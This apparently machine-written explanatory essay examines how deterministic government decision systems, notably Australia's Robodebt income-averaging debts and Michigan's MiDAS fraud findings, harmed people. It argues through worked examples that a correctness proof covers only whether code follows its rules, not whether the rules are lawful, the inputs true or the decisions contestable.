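# What deterministic government automation failures teach about proof-based AI decision systems

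## Rule-based decisions and what a proof about them can show

Governments use computer programs to calculate benefits, raise debts, detect fraud and impose penalties. Many of these programs are rule-based systems, which apply rules written by people and learn nothing from data. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation. Such systems are normally deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output. Anyone who has the rules and the input can redo the calculation by hand. A stronger check is a mathematical proof that the program follows its rules for every possible input. If someone can trace every step of a decision, or even prove it correct, is the decision safe for the person who receives it?

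Several deterministic government systems have harmed many people, so the answer is not obviously yes. It depends on how such a decision is made and which part of that process a proof covers.

### From statute to decision letter

A rule-based decision starts with a statute that sets out who qualifies for a payment and how much they get. A department then writes a policy manual on how staff should interpret the statute, and procedures on which forms, evidence and deadlines to use. Analysts condense these into business rules, which are conditional statements such as "if weekly income is under the limit, pay the full rate". Programmers turn the business rules into code. The code runs on data from the claimant and from employers, the tax office or other agencies' databases. It produces a result, which other software puts into a letter.

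Meaning can shift at every handover. Legislation prevails over policy, so a business rule that an analyst copied from an outdated manual has no legal force, even if the code implements it exactly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore advises agencies to cite the section of legislation behind each business rule, so that staff can trace the rule to its source and find it again when parliament amends the Act. "Income" can mean one thing in a tax database and another in a benefits Act, and the two systems will still exchange figures. Agencies also have to keep old rules available, because they may have to work out in March what they owed somebody the previous June. Publishing the business rules does not show whether the code implements them, so the Ombudsman recommends testing, with policy staff helping to run the test cases.

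Some provisions are hard to automate this way. Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances, and drafters often signal it with "may" or a standard such as "fit and proper person". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), which advises officials who commission Australian federal legislation, lists deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts among the riskier decisions to automate. A programmer cannot code "reasonable efforts" directly. If they substitute something countable, such as four phone calls a week, the program applies a rule that parliament did not enact. Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to get outside legal advice before automating any discretion.

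### Tracing, verifying, validating, proving

A decision is traceable if someone can reconstruct which rules and inputs produced it. Traceability is separate from determinism. A deterministic program's decisions can't be traced if the agency discards the input or doesn't record which version of the rules was running, while a lottery is traceable if its operator records the draw. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses the term more broadly, to include how a system came into being and for what purpose.

 

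*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a study of how companies release AI software, distinguishes whether a step can be traced from whether the evidence at the time justified taking it. The same distinction applies in a benefits office, which can have a complete record of a bad decision.

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. The *verification* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. Validation is checking that the specification is the right one for the law, the people and the purpose. One definition in NIST's *validation* entry refers to a stakeholder's "true needs and expectations". The systems engineering entries SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*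 distinguish whether the builders built the system right from whether they built the right system.

A conformance proof, the strongest form of verification, is a mathematical proof that a program or one of its outputs satisfies its specification. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a specification as a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. Before anything can be proved, the statute or policy must be translated into this form. This step is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI model does it.

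### A benefit with an income limit

Take an invented statute with one operative sentence: a person whose income in a week is below $500 receives $100 for that week. The agency records income in whole dollars. Write x for the recorded income and pay(x) for the amount the program pays. The specification is then:

- Precondition: x is a whole number, and x ≥ 0.
- Postcondition: if x < 500, then pay(x) = 100; if x ≥ 500, then pay(x) = 0.

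The programmer writes the calculation slightly differently, as programmers do:

```
room = 499 - x
if room >= 0:  pay 100
otherwise:     pay 0
```

The theorem is that for every x that meets the precondition, pay(x) meets the postcondition. If x < 500, then x is at most 499 because it is a whole number, so room is at least 0 and the program pays 100. If x ≥ 500, then room is at most −1 and the program pays 0. Every valid x falls under one of these two cases, which completes the proof.

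A proof can catch errors that tests miss. A tester who tries incomes of $200 and $800 learns only about those two incomes. If the programmer had typed 500 instead of 499 in the first line, both tests would still pass, but the program would wrongly pay a person who earned exactly $500. The theorem can't be proved for that faulty program, and trying to prove it would reveal the error at x = 500.

Large programs can have such proofs too. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), completed a proof of its functional correctness in 2009. They report that the verified code, about 10,000 lines, has had no functional correctness defects in more than 15 years of use. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover.

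The theorem's precondition requires earnings to be a whole number, so the theorem does not cover a claimant who earned $499.50, although the statute does. Somebody has to round the figure before the program runs. The theorem is true whichever way they round, but rounding down gives 499 and a payment, while rounding to the nearest dollar gives 500 and a refusal.

**The law changes.** Parliament raises the limit to $600, and nobody tells the software team. A woman who earns $550 now qualifies, but the program computes room as −51 and pays her nothing. If an engineer runs the proof checker again, it accepts the proof, because it compares the program with the specification and neither has changed. If someone had updated only the specification, the proof would have failed for every income from $500 to $599. That failure would be useful to the agency, but it depends on someone reading the new Act.

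*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of a program's correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. Smith wanted the profession to call this "relative consistency" instead. His example is a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14. This answer satisfies the specification but is useless, because the specification's author forgot to rule out 1 and C.

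This kind of forgetting is still common. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real software faults. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. It gained nothing when it had to write the specification itself. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) warns that a verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak. Newer models may write better specifications, but Ma and colleagues also hold that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language. That limit would apply to statutes, which are written in ordinary language. A programmer can ask the person who reported a fault what they meant, but courts decide what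 a statute means, and they may not rule until years after the program has started paying people, if they rule at all.

**The income is wrong.** The limit is $500 again. A man earned $450, but his employer's file includes a $200 bonus he never received, so the agency's record shows $650. The program returns pay(650) = 0, as the theorem requires, and he gets nothing. The statute concerns what he actually earned, so connecting the theorem to the statute requires a further premise, that x equals his actual income. No analysis of the code can establish that premise. A format check would not catch the error either, because 650 is a valid whole number. The Commonwealth Ombudsman singles out fields that a system fills in from older records, because outdated or unchecked data can enter that way without any officer examining it.

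Smith's more alarming example of the same problem came from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith saw no reason to think a correctness proof would have exposed the problem, because the designers' model of the sky did not include the moon. People who build verified systems accept this point. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a proof always rests on some assumptions about the physical world, which engineers have to validate by other means.

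Now suppose the agency closes its review office. The man with the phantom bonus still has his payslips but has nowhere to take them. He has lost contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it reversed. The theorem still holds because it does not cover the review office.

A longer specification could require that every refusal letter contain a paragraph on appeals, or that debt recovery wait 28 days, and a proof could cover both. Adding such requirements is probably worthwhile, but the proof would not show that anyone reads the appeal, believes the payslips and has the power to change the record. Those things depend on law and staffing. The later Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) asks officials to consider, where a person may replace an automated decision, whether the replacement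 can itself be reviewed on its merits.

Accountability also requires an identifiable person or body to explain the decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats records as support for accountability, alongside identifiable actors and institutions, such as courts, that can question those actors.

### The argument and four questions

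The argument for proof-based decisions is as follows. Opaque systems harm people because nobody outside can see an error in time to stop it. A proof removes the opacity by showing which rule the program applied and that it applied the rule without exception. Systems whose decisions come with proofs will therefore prevent such harm, and where they fail, the record will at least make someone answerable.

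Robodebt was an Australian scheme that calculated debts from averaged income. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* calls it opaque even though it used no AI, and cites research in which people more readily accept decisions as just when they can follow the reasoning. The 2022 *Submission* by AUSCL, an Australasian society for computers and law, and the UNSW Allens Hub, a university research centre, argues that transparent, traceable and appealable rules would have largely mitigated the scheme's harms. It draws on rules as code, the practice of publishing or drafting law in a form that a computer can execute.

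*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that agencies should use proofs to show "procedural regularity", meaning that officials announced the rules in advance and applied them consistently in each case. According to the paper, this gives later oversight reliable evidence, even when parts of the system must stay secret. A more ambitious version of the argument, for AI in general, is that formal verification could solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people they serve or affect have good reason to want.

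Neither group claims that a regular decision is thereby a good one. Kroll and colleagues write that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and AUSCL and the UNSW Allens Hub concede that a traceable decision under an unjust law is still unjust. The disagreement is over how much harm is left once those concessions are made, and only actual cases can settle that. Four questions make the cases comparable:

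1. Was the coded rule the law?
2. Did the code follow the rule?
3. Were the input facts true?
4. Could the person contest the result, and did anyone answer for it?

The case of the woman earning $550 is a failure on the first question, the mistyped 500 on the second, the phantom bonus on the third and the closed review office on the fourth. A conformance proof shows only whether the code followed the rule. Traceability helps with more than that, because a lawyer can use the citation beside each rule to check it against the Act, and a claimant can use the list of inputs to spot a false one. But in both cases someone still has to look and have the standing to object.

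Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A proof can show only that software meets its requirements, so if benefit systems resemble the machinery she has in mind, it will not rule out most of the harm.

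## Robodebt: debts calculated from averaged income

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly earnings evenly over the year. The calculation is a single division that anyone with the figures can repeat. The government later refunded several hundred thousand people because the method was inaccurate and had no basis in law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how this happened. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints Holmes's overview of her findings.

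### From a tax record to a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the department's benefits service, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. Employers separately tell the tax office how much they paid each worker and over what period, and they may give the period as the whole financial year.

Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years. It picked out about 20,000 files a year where a large overpayment looked likely. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the officer's work. It ran like this:

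1. The tax office supplied the income that each employer had reported.
2. A program compared that income with what the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period. When the period was a full year, each fortnight received one 26th of the total, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out.
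5. For each fortnight on benefit, the program reworked the payment as if the person had earned the averaged amount. It counted anything they had received above the reworked payment as a debt.
6. The department added a 10 per cent penalty and collected the money. It took deductions from current benefits, hired debt collectors and seized tax refunds.

The letter in the third step required recipients to show that they did not owe a debt, whereas officers had previously needed evidence that one existed. The department asked about pay from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on welfare. Others never saw the letter because the department sent it to an old address.

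Debt collection could also be automatic. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department's computers generated most of the notices that ordered the tax office or a bank to hand over a person's money. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) includes the account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, who told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

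### A worked example

Suppose a fruit packer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. When the season ends, she receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer gives the tax office the correct total but enters the whole year as the period she worked.

The thresholds of the income test varied with the year and the type of payment, so take one set for illustration. A recipient may earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Between A$104 and A$254 the benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar, and above A$254 it falls by 60 cents. Averaging gives the packer 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. The reduction for an income of A$1,000 is:

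- 0.50 × (254 − 104) = A$75.00
- 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = A$447.60
- total: A$522.60 a fortnight

If her benefit was at least that much, the program calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$522.60 = A$6,793.80. The penalty adds A$679.38, although she actually owes nothing.

To compare the program with the law, write y(i) for what she earned in fortnight i, N for the number of fortnights in the period, and Y for the total, y(1) + y(2) + … + y(N). Two specifications are then possible for the income that the program assigns to each fortnight:

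- Averaging rule: for every i, assessed(i) = Y / N.
- Statutory test: for every i, assessed(i) = y(i).

The statutory test reflects the Social Security Act 1991, which bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The program assigns Y / N to every fortnight, so it satisfies the averaging rule for every possible Y and every N above zero, which completes the conformance proof. It meets the statutory test only if y(i) = Y / N in every fortnight, meaning the person's pay never varies. For the packer, the program's figure is wrong by A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights.

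Better programming could not have solved this with the same data. Suppose a shop assistant earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, draws benefit in the same 13 fortnights as the packer and hides her wages from Centrelink. She really has been overpaid, by A$6,793.80. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, as the packer's does, and both women declared no income while on benefit. A deterministic program that receives only those figures must give both women the same answer, but the Act requires different ones. An engineer who used the statutory test as the specification therefore could not have completed the proof, and would have seen that the program needed pay figures for each fortnight. This is a point in favour of formal methods, though it depends on someone choosing the Act as the specification.

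The result also depended on the dates the packer's employer entered on a form. If the employer had entered the exact dates of the season, N would have been 13. The program would then have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the rest, and she would have had no debt.

Irregular earnings are common among people on income support. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor whose analysis the Royal Commission used, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings fits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He also found averaging inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

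### The legal advice of 2014 and the Cabinet paper of 2015

Government staff discovered the mismatch without a theorem prover. Human Services administered payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy behind them. When Human Services proposed the scheme in late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act's requirement to consider actual fortnightly income. Policy staff advised at about the same time that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

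In February 2015 Human Services sent a minute to Marise Payne, its minister, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, passing on Social Services' advice that the scheme would need legislative change. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal. They wrote that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. The version that went to Cabinet's expenditure committee on 25 March included a promise of ["no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated"]. The committee approved it that day. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by examining 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years to mid-2013.

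The Royal Commission observed that changing the law would have required parliament to alter retrospectively the basis on which people had already received benefits. The change would have met opposition in parliament and outside it. The gap between statute and business rule came from people who had good reason not to close it, rather than from a programmer misreading the law.

### Why the formula lasted until 2019

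The Department of Human Services had evidence of the likely error rate before the full launch. Only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. The Royal Commission reasoned that if the same share made contact at full scale, about 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The department launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, up from 20,000 a year. Alan Tudge, by then the minister for human services, celebrated the increase in a press release quoted in Colquhoun's *The Robodebt Scandal* (2023). By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

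The Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid" in its chapter on automation, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The program could take only the actions its business rules defined, and would keep taking them until a person changed the rules. A Centrelink whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence a recipient or employer had already provided. A conformance proof would certify that the program followed its rules without exception, which here meant applying the same mistake to everyone with irregular pay.

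Outsiders could see the error in the formula within months of the launch, but the government kept using the method for almost three more years. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 to explain why averages gave wrong results. Newspapers carried stories of false debts throughout that summer, including an account of a young man's suicide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls that he gave his own warning in 2017 and could hardly believe the department was using averages.

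Part of the explanation is an investigation that cleared the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services supplied a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. That was untrue, because the original proposal had already let people correct them. The Ombudsman's office now advises agencies to record which section of the law supports each business rule, and no section supported averaging.

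The Ombudsman, an independent reviewer, examined the business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. He had asked the right question, whether the rules matched the law, but his answer was wrong. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. A proof that the software followed the rules would not have corrected his mistake, and ministers might have cited it too, since they could have truthfully said that the calculation was mathematically verified.

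The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body where people could appeal government decisions, did better on the law but had little effect on the program. Several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what somebody had earned. Human Services disagreed and should have referred the cases to Social Services to consider an appeal, which could have produced a ruling from the tribunal's higher tier. Instead, it followed the tribunal's orders for the person concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

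In 2018 one tribunal ruling did lead Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The tribunal member had found averaging unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. In August the firm sent a draft which concluded that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine entitlement. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

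### What ended it

In 2019, two women's cases in the Federal Court forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case, rather than defend its method and obtain a ruling. It also followed its lawyers' suggestion to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser.

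In that opinion, given in September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. This is the same condition as in the worked example, y(i) = Y / N for every fortnight.

The government then settled the second case, *Amato v Commonwealth*. In November 2019, as part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. A few days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. The decisive change was that the government's own lawyers would no longer support its position in court. The court had needed no new technical evidence about the program.

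### Refunds, settlements and misconduct findings

In 2020 the government promised to refund every repayment of a debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel any unpaid amounts. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. Officials could do this only because their records showed which debts involved averaging and who had paid them. Because the error was uniform, one test identified the affected debts, and nobody had to reconstruct the reasoning of thousands of caseworkers. With poor records, many of these people would probably have had to prove their claims individually, again without the payslips they needed.

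*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the scheme's net cost at A$565 million. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

Compensation took longer. Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start, for A$112 million on top of the refunds. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The court approved that settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion,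 which evidently includes refunds or cancelled debts as well as compensation.

The second settlement needed its own Act of Parliament. Compensation can count as income, so a payout for a false welfare debt might have reduced the victim's current welfare payment. The Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026 prevents this by exempting the payouts from tax and income tests. About 125,000 people could benefit, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The bill passed the Senate on 17 September 2026, a week after its introduction (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the company financing the case had appealed, so the litigation may continue.

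Holding individuals to account has been slower still. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a new federal body. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) recounts that the NACC announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate, essentially because an investigation would add nothing in the public interest. The NACC reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025, under a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest with one of the six.

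In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its finding that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

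The two inquiries differ over what officials believed. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the plan no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered it possible that colleagues had persuaded Withnell of this by 26 February 2015, but still found that he had deliberately misled the officers. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, takes the outcome as clearing him of the charge that he misled Cabinet. The program's arithmetic was simple, but lawyers have spent years working out who knew what, which even a perfect log of its calculations would not have recorded.

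The Royal Commission listed 57 recommendations, and the Australian Government accepted 56 of them fully or in principle. BTW Media explains that the government rejected the other, which would have made Cabinet documents easier to obtain, and counts it as a closing observation. Some of the accepted recommendations address the failures of 2015 and 2017. Budget proposals should disclose whether they need new legislation and include the relevant legal advice, and officials should have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman.

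The government has made less progress on two recommendations about automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked it to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and business rules open to independent experts. The commission also asked for a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) said in April that nothing had changed on either, though the Attorney-General's Department has consulted on new rules in *Use of Automated decision-making by government*.

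Carney is the professor whose article helped change the tribunal's position in 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he expects the reforms as a whole to protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The history supports his caution. Open business rules would have let critics find the error sooner, perhaps before the launch, but they had already found it by the end of 2016.

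### The four questions

**Was the coded rule the law?** No, and the scheme had other legal problems besides averaging. The 10 per cent penalty required proof that a person had failed to report a change in income, but officials seem to have inferred that failure from the averaged debt. The letters told people they had to respond, but did not invoke any legal power that would have required them to.

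**Did the code follow the rule?** The averaging itself appears to have worked as its designers intended, but other parts of the software did not. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it treated some allowances wrongly. It could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Formal verification might well have caught the first two faults. Catching the third would have required a specification of when two names belong to the same employer, which is harder to write. Correcting all three faults would not have changed the packer's A$6,793.80 debt.

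**Were the input facts true?** The yearly totals were often correct. The packer's employer reported her pay correctly, so an audit of the tax data would have found no error. The error arose when the program divided her total and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight. In the earlier phantom bonus example, by contrast, the record was wrong before the program ran. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their yearly figure because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the program would then average it and charge them with a debt.

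People could appeal throughout the scheme, but the department made it hard. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would go online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. A person who won at the tribunal could have their own debt corrected, but the department kept sending letters to others. The public paid for the refunds and compensation. A commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, but it will not refer those findings to prosecutors.

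## MiDAS: automatic findings of unemployment fraud in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's earnings and treated any mismatch as an overpayment. It also treated the mismatch as proof that the person had lied. When the agency later reviewed the cases, it withdrew about 70 per cent of the fraud findings.

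The state had reasons to want such a system. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Auditors had also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

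### From a flag to a finding of fraud

Claimants sued, and the court records describe the program in detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued in December 2020, MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied "logic trees", branching if-then rules that the agency had written:

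1. MiDAS compared a claimant's record with what employers had reported, and flagged differences.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper mail had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it found that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
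4. It ended any benefits the person was still receiving and demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it intercepted their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Staff could do most of these steps themselves. When MiDAS advanced a case on its own, the log labeled that stage "batch", so anyone with access could see which steps had been automatic.

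Many flags came from "income spreading", the same kind of averaging as Robodebt's. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so MiDAS divided each quarter's wages evenly among its weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* summarised this account from the claimants' allegations.

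The agency appears to have used an average of Khadija Cole's earnings. It found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014, and that it had overpaid her by exactly $362 in each, for a total of $4,706. The penalty was four times that, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, but an average of her earnings could not have shown whether she had lied.

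### Kristen Mendyk's wages and tax refunds

Kristen Mendyk received benefits from July 2011 to March 2012, and a former employer then disputed her claim. On 4 November 2013, the agency sent a fraud questionnaire to an address in Saint Charles where she says she no longer lived. She did not reply, and she had not answered an earlier questionnaire in 2012. A staff member opened three fraud cases, which the log records as decided by "batch". The log shows the stages changing within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, but did not address the "batch" entries.

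By February 2014 Mendyk owed $9,355 in overpayments, $22,702 in penalties (about 2.4 times the overpayments) and $691.15 in interest. Patti Jo Cahoo, another claimant, received the full fourfold penalty of $28,380 on an overpayment of $7,095. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the state collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk's tax refunds and wages. Several of its letters to her came back undeliverable, including an October 2016 notice that it had reconsidered her case. She filed for bankruptcy that December. The agency opposed her in the bankruptcy case too, and in April 2017 she signed a judgment in which she admitted fraud and was required to pay just under $6,800.

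Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages and should have kept her address up to date. She said she first learned of the findings in 2017, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that she had been checking her online account regularly since January 2014. Still, she maintained that the wrong figure was a mistake. MiDAS could not tell whether it was a mistake or a lie, and the difference between the two was $22,702.

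### Why silence does not show intent

The legal test and the logic tree can be written side by side:

- Legal test: a claimant committed fraud only if the agency overpaid them and they intended to mislead it.
- Logic tree: a claimant committed fraud if MiDAS flagged them and they did not reply by the deadline.

The second rule does not mention intent, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine it. People fail to reply for many reasons. MiDAS could review claims from up to six years earlier, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long ago and had no reason to check their accounts. Cahoo said the email she received was generic and did not indicate that anything important was waiting.

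Silence could still be some evidence of guilt if liars are less likely to answer. Suppose MiDAS flags 100 people, of whom 20 lied, and 15 of the liars and 40 of the 80 honest people do not reply. The program then declares 55 people fraudsters, but only 15 of them (27 per cent) lied. Because honest people outnumber liars four to one, a silent person would be more likely a liar than not only if liars were over four times as likely as honest people to stay silent. Here they can be at most twice as likely, since half of the honest people stay silent. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any group in which most people are honest and many of them miss their mail.

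The best defence of the rule is that courts also enter default judgments against people who do not respond, and an agency that could never close a case without a reply would recover very little. But a default is only fair if the person knew what was at stake, and the questionnaire introduced for MiDAS left out the older version's warning that silence would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency could also have limited defaults to repayment, which doesn't depend on the claimant's intent.

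### What the error rates count

Two figures often quoted about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate and 40,000 people falsely accused, come from different counts.

The 93 per cent figure comes from a 2016 review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had checked only some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 automatically decided cases, overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462. The 40,000 figure is the approximate number of people whose cases the agency was reviewing in early 2017 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017), so it includes people whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl combines the two counts, applying the 93 per cent to more than 60,000 findings and describing all 40,000 people as wrongly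 accused.

The agency published a fuller count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, and separates those the computer decided alone from those it passed to an investigator. In 2015, the agency also pulled back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a hearing before a judge and reviewed them separately. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) gives the early results of that review.

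| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings that did not stand |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled back from appeal judges, 2015 | 7,328 | about 92% |
| Decided by computer alone, first review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer alone, final count, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases, 2017 | 62,784 | 70% |

The 2017 figures exclude a further 4,955 cases that had already been through appeals. The agency also quotes a broader figure, that administrative judges reversed or changed its decision in 41 per cent of all cases in the year to September 2016.

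SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports 43,928 reversed cases. WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reported this as 44,000 people, but some people had more than one case. The full set of 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people, or about 1.26 cases per person. If that ratio also holds for the reversals, MiDAS wrongly accused roughly 35,000 people of fraud. The usual figure of 40,000 is close to this estimate, although it began as a count of everyone accused.

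The agency reported that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In other reversals, the evidence was too weak. Among 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

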